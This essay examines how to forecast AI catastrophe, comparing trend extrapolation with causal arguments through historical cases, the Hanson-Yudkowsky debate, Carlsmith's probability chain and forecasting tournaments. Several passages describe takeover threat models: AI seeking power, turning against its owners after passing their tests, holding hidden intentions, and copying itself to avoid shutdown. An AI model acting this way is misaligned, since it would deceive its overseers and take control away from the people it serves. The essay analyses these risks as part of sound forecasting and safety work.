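*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues, used a simulation of causes, though critics often cite it as a classic failure of extrapolation. Its computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", industry uses up the most accessible resources and must spend more and more of its capital on extracting the rest, until output and then population fall. Extending the trends of 1972 would have shown continued growth, so the forecast of decline came entirely from the mechanism.

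The forecast has not clearly failed either, since the standard run puts the collapse around the middle of the twenty-first century. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared several of the model's scenarios with data. Two fitted best, according to a summary published by the Club of Rome, which commissioned the original study. One ends in a sharp decline in human welfare, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. Several of their curves separate only after 2020, so the data could not distinguish between them. *Recalibration of limits to growth* adjusted the model to match the data better and still got a collapse, though most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

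A model that predicts collapse and one that predicts a plateau can look alike while growth continues, so a good fit during those years is little evidence that a model is right about what happens after growth stops. The same problem made it hard to tell a sigmoid from an exponential in METR's data. *The Limits to Growth* therefore isn't yet evidence for or against mechanistic forecasting.

### Rutherford and Szilard

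In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon realized that if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934. Enrico Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago nine years after Rutherford's speech.

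Rutherford was also reasoning from a mechanism, so the story is not simply a case of a mechanistic argument outperforming a trend. Physicists at the time transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the beam used far more energy than the hits released. He was right about that process but wrongly assumed that nobody would find another.

Szilard's argument was also incomplete, because he did not know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, wrongly, and by late 1938 he was ready to give up the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. His reasoning had shown that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed, but not that such an element existed. We also can't infer from this case how often such arguments succeed, because nobody keeps a list of the mechanisms that physicists imagined but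 that never worked.

### Extrapolating the cost of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation systematically instead of relying on famous cases. They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. For each past year, they extended the trend using only the data available by then and compared the forecast with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

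They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves every later cost. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *K* is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

E[(error / *K*)²] = (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

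The *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the slope. With five past changes, the squared error is 2.4 one year ahead and 200 twenty years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root of the squared error, therefore grows about ninefold, from 1.5 to 14 times the size of a typical yearly shock. With 16 past changes, the typical error at 20 years is only about 7 times that size.

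Actual squared errors grew with time much as this formula predicts, but they were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond corrected for the clustering and applied the method to solar modules, whose price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. They estimated a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The formula also implies, as a rule of thumb, that the error from misjudging the slope exceeds the error from future shocks once *τ* is greater than *m*, meaning the forecast covers a longer period than the data. If METR's time horizon behaves like these costs, a trend fitted to models released since 2023 would pass that point about three years ahead.

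Adding a cause to the forecast made little difference to its accuracy. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared plain time trends with Wright's law, which says that costs fall as total production rises. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is to be expected if production grows at a steady rate, since both methods then predict the same steady fall in cost. If production suddenly surged or stopped, their predictions would differ, and knowing the cause should help.

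However, the set of technologies was selected partly by outcome. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting its cost in the 1950s could not have known to leave it out. Technologies that fail early may also leave no cost data. Extrapolation therefore has a good record for the cost of technologies that are known to have improved. Expert judgement is not obviously better, since US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

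### Hanson's outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Their main subject was "foom", Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion that takes place in a single AI system within weeks or even hours.

Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. If the next transition speeds up growth by a factor in the same range, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. In *AI Risk Again*, his 2023 restatement of this position, Hanson expects the transition within the next few centuries, thinks it will take about a decade, and considers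 AI its most likely cause.

Hanson expects major change, but he also uses the history of earlier transitions to argue against sudden extermination. In those transitions, he says, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly wiped out the rest. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one small project to find an extraordinarily powerful innovation and keep it from its rivals. The resulting system must also manage its own enormous size, have plans of its own, and turn against its owners after passing their tests. Hanson grants that this is logically possible but finds it very far from anything in human experience.

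He adds that large organisations are already superintelligent compared with individuals. Their leaders take more than their share, but competition keeps the amount tolerable, and he thinks people could tolerate two to four times as much from AI. A transition lasting a decade would also leave time for ordinary testing to find faults.

Hanson's rule that an idea must first work on familiar cases is meant to catch theories that have only been fitted to the past. Mechanistic arguments can still meet this standard. Szilard's idea would have met it fairly well, because chemists already used chain reactions to explain explosions. Instrumental convergence meets it less well. Companies and governments with different aims do seek money and influence, as the argument predicts, but as Grace pointed out, they have mostly not ended up controlling everything.

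In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion of Hanson's post, commenters question his history. One objects that three past transitions are far too few to predict how long the next will take. Another argues that each transition began with a small group. Modern humans started as perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa, and the other human species are gone. Farming and industry also spread from limited areas, and few hunter-gatherers remain.

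This second objection exposes a weakness in using total growth as the trend. A curve of the world economy includes the winners of each transition but does not show the losers, such as the other human species, for whom the arrival of ours was a slow catastrophe. The curve would keep rising even if AI systems took over production and people got nothing.

Hanson's confidence in testing also looks too high. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and a flaw called Log4Shell for about seven, although nobody had deliberately concealed either one. In 2023 Hanson could also say that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which he described as self-improving agents with broad abilities and hidden intentions. Companies have since deployed agents that work for hours, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI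 is speeding up AI research. Hidden intentions remain unproven, but current systems are closer to the feared ones than the chatbots of 2023 were.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that people choose different reference classes for AI. The table illustrates this with four classes from Hanson's post and the discussion of it.

| Past cases | What happened | What they suggest about AI |
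|---|---|---|
| The arrival of farming and industry | Growth sped up enormously | An economy that doubles within months |
| Alarms about automation, about every 30 years since the 1930s | Machines did not take all the jobs | Another false alarm |
| Warnings about new technologies in general | Most were exaggerated, according to one commenter | Very little danger |
| Groups with a large new advantage | They displaced other human species and most hunter-gatherers | People could lose control |

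Choosing between these rows requires judging which similarities matter. The third row also needs better data. Another commenter asks whether anyone has a full list of such warnings, and notes that people have also made plenty of false promises about technology. That commenter would rather judge a technology by facts about it than by the psychology of the people discussing it. According to another comment in the same discussion, anyone who has thought hard about which trends are fundamental already has a model.

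Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who shares Yudkowsky's fears, made a more general objection in 2023. He asked readers to imagine that the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, and to predict whether humanity would die out. He argued that the sensible method is to work out the effects of the blast, and that nobody would call the bomb survivable because past economic transitions took longer than a few minutes. He concluded that forecasters must think about causes before they can tell whether a trend is relevant. He accepted that the outside view helps correct a known bias, such as people's optimism about when they will finish a project, but saw no reason to trust it in general.

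Shapira is right that we can't tell from a trend alone when to use it. But his example is an easy one for mechanistic reasoning, because physicists have exploded many nuclear weapons and measured the results. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the comparison assumes the kind of knowledge that Hanson thinks is missing. Shapira's argument shows that we should consider causes when choosing which trend to use, but not that an untested account of causes deserves more trust than a trend.

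### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reviewer searched about 700 pages of the debate and related writing for predictions that events had since tested, and found five that were fairly clear.

| Question | Whose view was closer |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so |
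| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought so |
| Would an improvement to one system also help others? | Hanson, who thought so |
| Would progress depend on huge amounts of computing power? | Hanson, who stressed hardware more |

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. The reviewer gave Hanson a slight lead overall and thought that Hanson's rule had held up well. The reviewer also thought that Hanson's ideas from economics, such as that new industries settle on common designs, had led to better predictions than Yudkowsky's inferences from human evolution.

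The lead is fragile. Some readers would have given Yudkowsky the third point, because companies mostly train new models from scratch instead of reusing what old ones learned. Other disagreements were too vague to score. For example, Hanson thought AI would need much of what humanity had already learned. AlphaGo Zero later counted against this view by mastering Go without studying any human games, but language models support it because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

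The score doesn't show that trends beat mechanisms either, because Hanson's successful predictions about sharing relied on a mechanism, an account of why designs converge. Yudkowsky also rejected Cyc for a mechanistic reason, arguing that a database of English words would contain no knowledge of the world if someone replaced the words with random symbols. The debate mainly compared well-tested ideas about causes with new ones, and the well-tested ideas did somewhat better.

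### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts for specific tests are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. Forecasters were about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. On a test of simple computer use, they expected a score of 60 per cent, and models reached 72.6 per cent. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

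On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40 per cent and models reached 40.7 per cent. The starting score was 2 per cent, or 24 per cent with OpenAI's o3 model, so a forecast of no further progress would have been far too low.

These results do not show that extrapolation is the best method, because a median combines the answers of people who may have reasoned in different ways.

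### Why success with capabilities doesn't carry over

A forecaster who correctly predicted a benchmark score has shown some understanding of what AI systems can do. Forecasting catastrophe also requires understanding what goals the systems would have and how people would respond, which benchmark forecasts don't test.

Ehrlich was often good at predicting physical trends but not their effects on people. He correctly predicted that world population would keep growing fast, and it grew by more than 800 million during the 1980s, the largest increase in any decade up to then. He was wrong that this growth would make his five metals more expensive. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later challenged Simon to bet on 15 other trends, including rising temperatures, rising carbon dioxide and shrinking tropical forests. Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15, but he declined, comparing the offer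 to betting on the condition of an Olympic track when he wanted to bet on the athletes' performances.

Alexander's success in predicting that language models would improve is a reason to take his dates seriously, but it gives little support to his estimate of the odds of extinction. Pinker's mistakes about language models are a reason to rely less on his view that AI will stay limited, but they are not evidence that a capable system would have dangerous goals. To build a relevant record, forecasters would have to predict events closer to the disputed mechanism, such as how often new models will deceive their developers or whether a training method that works in tests will keep working in real use.

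### What survivors can learn from the past

Human extinction cannot appear in any human record, because nobody would be left to write it down. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 per cent a century in 1,000 worlds and 50 per cent a century in another 1,000. After three centuries, about 970 of the safer worlds and 125 of the dangerous ones still have people in them. None of these 1,095 worlds has a human extinction in its records, so their historians cannot tell from its absence which kind of world they live in.

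Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from being alive. If the historians reason as though someone had picked them at random from all the surviving worlds, they will put the chance that theirs is one of the safer ones at 970 in 1,095, or 89 per cent. If they count only what they would see given that they survived, they learn nothing, because they would see the same clean record whether or not their world was one of the safer ones.

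Simon relies on survival in this way in Reason's *Does Doom Loom?*, where he argues that if humanity had not developed habits that increased its resources, he would not have been there to write the article. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he suggests that societies with habits that favoured survival outlasted the others. This plausibly explains how people came to cope with familiar shortages, but Simon acknowledges that it applies only where conditions resemble those of the past. He mentions the dinosaurs as a possible example of what can happen when conditions change.

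Some failed warnings are still useful evidence, because people would have survived to record the disaster if it had happened. If machines had taken all the jobs in the 1960s, people would have been around to record it, so the false alarms about automation show that such alarms are often wrong. The same is true of predicted famines. Historians can also study disasters that killed many people but not everyone, and peoples who lost control of their future while others survived to describe it.

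A simpler difficulty with AI is that nobody has yet built a system that could overpower humanity. The years without an AI catastrophe therefore include no tests of the danger that the forecasts describe.

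## Combining trends and mechanisms in one probability

The usual way to put a probability on AI catastrophe is to multiply the chance that a dangerous capability arrives by the chance that catastrophe follows if it does:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability arrives) × P(catastrophe | capability arrives)

The vertical bar means "given that". Trends inform the first factor, and mechanisms inform the second. Most published estimates split the factors further into a chain of premises, each with a probability.

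### A four-premise estimate

*The Basic Case For Doom*, by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a short chain of this kind. The last column of the table shows what the total would be if one premise were certain and the other three were unchanged.

| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| People will build superintelligent AI (in the next decade) | 50% | 12.6% |
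| It will be agent-like, with long-term goals it tries to pursue | 60% | 10.5% |
| People will fail to align it, meaning to give it the goals they want | 30% | 21% |
| An unaligned, agent-like AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad | 70% | 9% |

The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, or 6.3 per cent.

The blogger supports the first premise mostly with trends, such as the few years it took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-5. The support for the second includes both a mechanism (companies have reasons to build systems that plan) and a trend (AI has been completing longer and longer tasks). The last two premises rest on mechanisms, including instrumental convergence.

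Making a premise certain divides the total by that premise's probability. Proof that superintelligence will arrive within the decade would only double the estimate, to 12.6 per cent. If trends also made the second premise certain, the total would reach 21 per cent, which is also what it would be if people learned only that alignment will fail. Someone who starts from these numbers and raises their estimate with every new benchmark score should stop at 12.6 per cent, unless they also learn something about the system's goals or people's ability to control it. Trends could lower the estimate by a larger factor than they could raise it, since proof that nobody can build superintelligence this decade would reduce the decade's estimate to zero.

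A trend can raise the total probability more when the forecaster initially gives the first premise a lower probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, proof of arrival would multiply the total by 20.

### Carlsmith's longer chain

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses six premises and a deadline of 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith gave these probabilities, each assuming that the earlier premises are true:

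- It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
- There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
- Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
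- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95 per cent).

The product of the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his six premises is about 5 per cent. If the first premise, which comes from his forecast of AI progress, were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9 per cent. When he tried low and high values for all six premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

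Other researchers reviewed the report and supplied their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts the median of their overall estimates at 9.15 per cent. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about a tenth of such experts would say more than 17 per cent. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown.

The same model lets a user combine the chain with an outside view by giving each a weight. If the chain gives 9.15 per cent, the outside view gives 1 per cent, and the user trusts the chain three times as much, the weighted average is (3 × 9.15 + 1) / 4 = 7.1 per cent. The weights show how much the user trusts each kind of argument, but the user still has to choose them by judgement.

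### Premises that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of premises is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises came true. Such probabilities are hard to estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best an even chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 per cent. A candidate who has won four stages probably has strengths that will help in the others. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, but argues that Silver more likely failed to imagine how much four victories would change his opinion of Trump.

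The chance of misalignment probably depends on when superintelligence arrives, because researchers have less time to solve alignment if it comes soon. Suppose a forecaster put the third premise of the four-premise chain at 30 per cent without thinking about dates, but would put it at 45 per cent for a superintelligence built this decade. Using 45 per cent raises the total from 6.3 to 9.5 per cent, and proof that superintelligence will arrive this decade would raise it further, to 18.9 per cent. A capability trend can therefore affect the total more than it did in the first calculation, but the extra effect depends on a mechanism that connects speed to safety.

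A forecaster can allow for this by giving each period its own chance of catastrophe. The numbers in this table are invented.

| When superintelligence arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance that catastrophe follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 2046 to 2100 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Not by 2100 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 8.5 per cent. If new data moved 20 percentage points from the third row to the first, the total would rise to 10.5 per cent. Doubling the chances that catastrophe follows would instead raise it to 17 per cent.

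### Too many steps

People tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so multiplying the probabilities of enough steps makes almost any outcome look unlikely. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of about 11 per cent.

Bentham's Bulldog has also published a five-stage estimate, which Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticised. It gives a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 per cent that better methods fail too, 40 per cent that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that the systems can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 per cent.

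The five-stage estimate is less than half of the shorter one's 6.3 per cent, although it covers the whole future and the shorter one covers only superintelligence built within a decade. Much of the difference comes from splitting one premise. The shorter estimate puts the chance that alignment fails at 30 per cent, while the five-stage estimate requires two separate failures at 30 per cent each, which makes 9 per cent.

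The blogger replied to this kind of criticism that the later numbers are conditional on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of steps an argument depends on. Both points are fair, but the two estimates are still hard to reconcile.

Splitting can also inflate a risk estimate. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent feels modest for any one year. The chance of dying at some point in the century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

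One check is to estimate the same outcome with a different number of steps. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also restated it as a list of ways things could go well. He doubted that rewording the argument removed much bias, since he was already used to his six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. An estimate from someone who hasn't seen the first answer would be a better check.

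### Missing routes and mismatched deadlines

A chain gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because AI systems could seek power in ways that don't fit all six premises, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. His figure also excludes the risk that people use AI to do terrible things. Bentham's Bulldog puts that risk at 8 per cent, about three times the five-stage figure for misalignment. Neither chain covers the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no AI system has to seek power. Forecasters should add such routes to the total without counting the same catastrophe twice.

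A less obvious error comes from leaving deadlines out of some premises. In the four-premise estimate, only the first premise has a deadline, so the 6.3 per cent is the chance that people build superintelligence within a decade and that it causes a catastrophe at some point, perhaps much later. The chance of catastrophe *within* the decade is lower. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive at any time in the decade and any catastrophe came five years later, only half of the catastrophes would happen within the decade, and the chance would be 3.15 per cent. The chance of catastrophe over several decades is higher, because superintelligence could also arrive in the second or third.

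### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out how much informed people disagree, which estimates by single authors can't show. The participants were 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

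The institute offered prizes for good written explanations. It couldn't reward correct forecasts of extinction, so for questions about years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for catastrophes caused by AI. Extinction here includes the population falling below 5,000.

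| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on that measure put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent. This may reflect better judgement, but superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting one another's answers, and they are a small group who often talk to each other.

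Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

A survey after the tournament helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Among superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among experts, it rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it, so most of the gap came from different views about what would happen once AGI existed.

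Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions for AI spending and training efficiency into a model by Epoch AI that estimates when AI will transform the economy. The model gave a 53 per cent chance of this by 2070, but the superforecasters said 3.75 per cent when asked directly. They had forecast only some of the model's inputs and may have had good reasons to distrust the rest. Still, readers can't assume that a forecaster who predicts certain trends also accepts a model's estimate based on them.

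### How accurate the tournament has been so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month.

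Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat that rule.

These results support using trends for the capability premise, at least over a few years. They don't show whose extinction forecast to trust, because participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

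### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

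The participants forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. This definition leaves out a future in which people survive in large numbers but AI controls everything, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the discussion hadn't caused their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4 as a reason.

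Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Forecasts of basic capability don't seem to explain it either, because sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and concerned participants 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four other matters:

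- how long AI would take to get far beyond people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult
- how well society would respond

These disagreements reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

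The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides' forecasts closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Many sceptics thought their own estimates of existential risk were worryingly high. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether disaster could come this century.

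### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

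The panel may still underestimate the pace of AI capability trends. Experts expected the longest METR time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of over 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

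A reader can combine these figures with their own view of the trend. Ignoring rates of progress in between, someone who thinks rapid progress is 30 per cent likely gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 60 per cent likely gets 6.8 per cent. However likely the reader thinks rapid progress is, the estimate cannot exceed 10 per cent unless they disagree with the panel about what rapid progress leads to.

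### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024). They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it limits, and that nobody can supply such reasons for these numbers.

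They consider three possible sources for a probability. Past cases don't help, because nothing similar enough has happened. Theory doesn't help either. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development and government. That leaves personal judgements, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

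A forecaster's good record on other questions wouldn't show that they can judge the risk of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but such rare events barely affect the score, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

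The podcast *Doom Debates* replied in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their main point, because they object to how unreliable the estimates are, not to making them.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a better answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" don't show how likely the speaker thinks something is. Numbers also let people compare how they would react to new evidence. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million, thinks a huge AI-enabled cyberattack is 1 per cent likely, and would raise that estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1 per cent of one in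 a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the stated risk. The slip supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have spotted it if she had written "very unlikely".

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast without a track record. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

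Another commenter raised a problem for optimists and pessimists alike. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single probability may already assume that people will act. If astronomers expect to deflect an asteroid, the chance that it hits Earth is low, but the mission is still needed. The five-stage estimate of 2.6 per cent likewise assumes a 60 per cent chance that people will shut dangerous systems down, so using it to argue against preparing for shutdowns would undermine the estimate itself.

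Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these forecasts can't support a policy that depends on the exact figure. Suppose a restriction is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 per cent. The concerned group's 20 per cent would justify it and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would not, and nobody has shown which group is better at such forecasts. But either figure would justify a less burdensome precaution that is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

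### Reading someone else's number

- **Outcome and date.** Check whether the number refers to extinction, loss of control or the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and whether every step has the same deadline.
- **Trend premises.** Set them to 100 per cent. Whatever doubt remains is about mechanisms.
- **Later steps.** Look for signs that the forecaster imagined the earlier steps coming true, including how soon they happened.
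- **Length of the chain.** Merge some steps, estimate the merged step afresh and see whether the total changes.
- **Missing routes.** Look for misuse and gradual loss of control as well as AI systems that seek power.
- **Human response.** Find out whether the number assumes that people will act to reduce the danger.
- **Track record.** Count correct forecasts of AI progress in favour of the dates only.
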